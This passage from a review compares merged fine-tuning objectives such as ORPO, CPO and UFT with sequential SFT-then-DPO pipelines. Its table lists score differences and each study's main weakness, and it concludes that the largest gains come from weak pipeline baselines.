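The table shows the merged method's score minus the sequential pipeline's, in percentage points. "After SFT" marks rows where the merged loss replaced only the second stage. PAFT appears for comparison, although it is not strictly a merged objective.

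| Study | Merged minus sequential | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **By the inventors** | | |
| Hong and colleagues, ORPO on Phi-2 | +21.2 on AlpacaEval 1 | DPO barely improved on SFT |
| Fernando and colleagues, ALRIGHT | +20 to +31 in win rate | No stopping rule for the pipeline |
| Wang, Bi and colleagues, UFT on Qwen 32B | +6.7 on IFEval, 0.0 on AlpacaEval 2 | Pipeline's settings not reported |
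| Hua and colleagues, IFT | −0.5 on AlpacaEval 2, +2.1 on five benchmarks | Different data for each method |
| Pang and colleagues, DPO + NLL | +12.8 on GSM8K | All runs began from a finished chat model |
| Pentyala and colleagues, PAFT on Mistral 7B | +1.7 on six benchmarks | Pipeline faced the best of five merges |
| **By others** | | |
| Hua and colleagues, ORPO from raw Mistral | −1.4 on AlpacaEval 2, +5.4 on TruthfulQA | One low learning rate for all methods |
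| Meng and colleagues, ORPO after SFT | −0.4 to −11.8 on AlpacaEval 2 | No spread across runs |
| *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, CPO after SFT | −0.2 to −9.5 on AlpacaEval 2 | Small hyperparameter search |
| Feng and Pilanci, ORPO after SFT | −1.6 to −16.8 on a variant of AlpacaEval 2 | Signs of badly trained baselines |
| *Edit Once, Update Everywhere*, ORPO after SFT | +4.6 on fact editing | DPO ended below SFT |
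| Limozin and colleagues, SFT mixed with reinforcement learning | −3.8 in maths on Qwen | Most merged scores copied from the original papers |

The gains of 20 points or more come from comparisons in which the pipeline's second stage achieved little or ran without a stopping rule. In the chat comparisons by other researchers, DPO clearly improved on the SFT model it started from, and the merged loss never scored higher than DPO on the length-controlled measure.
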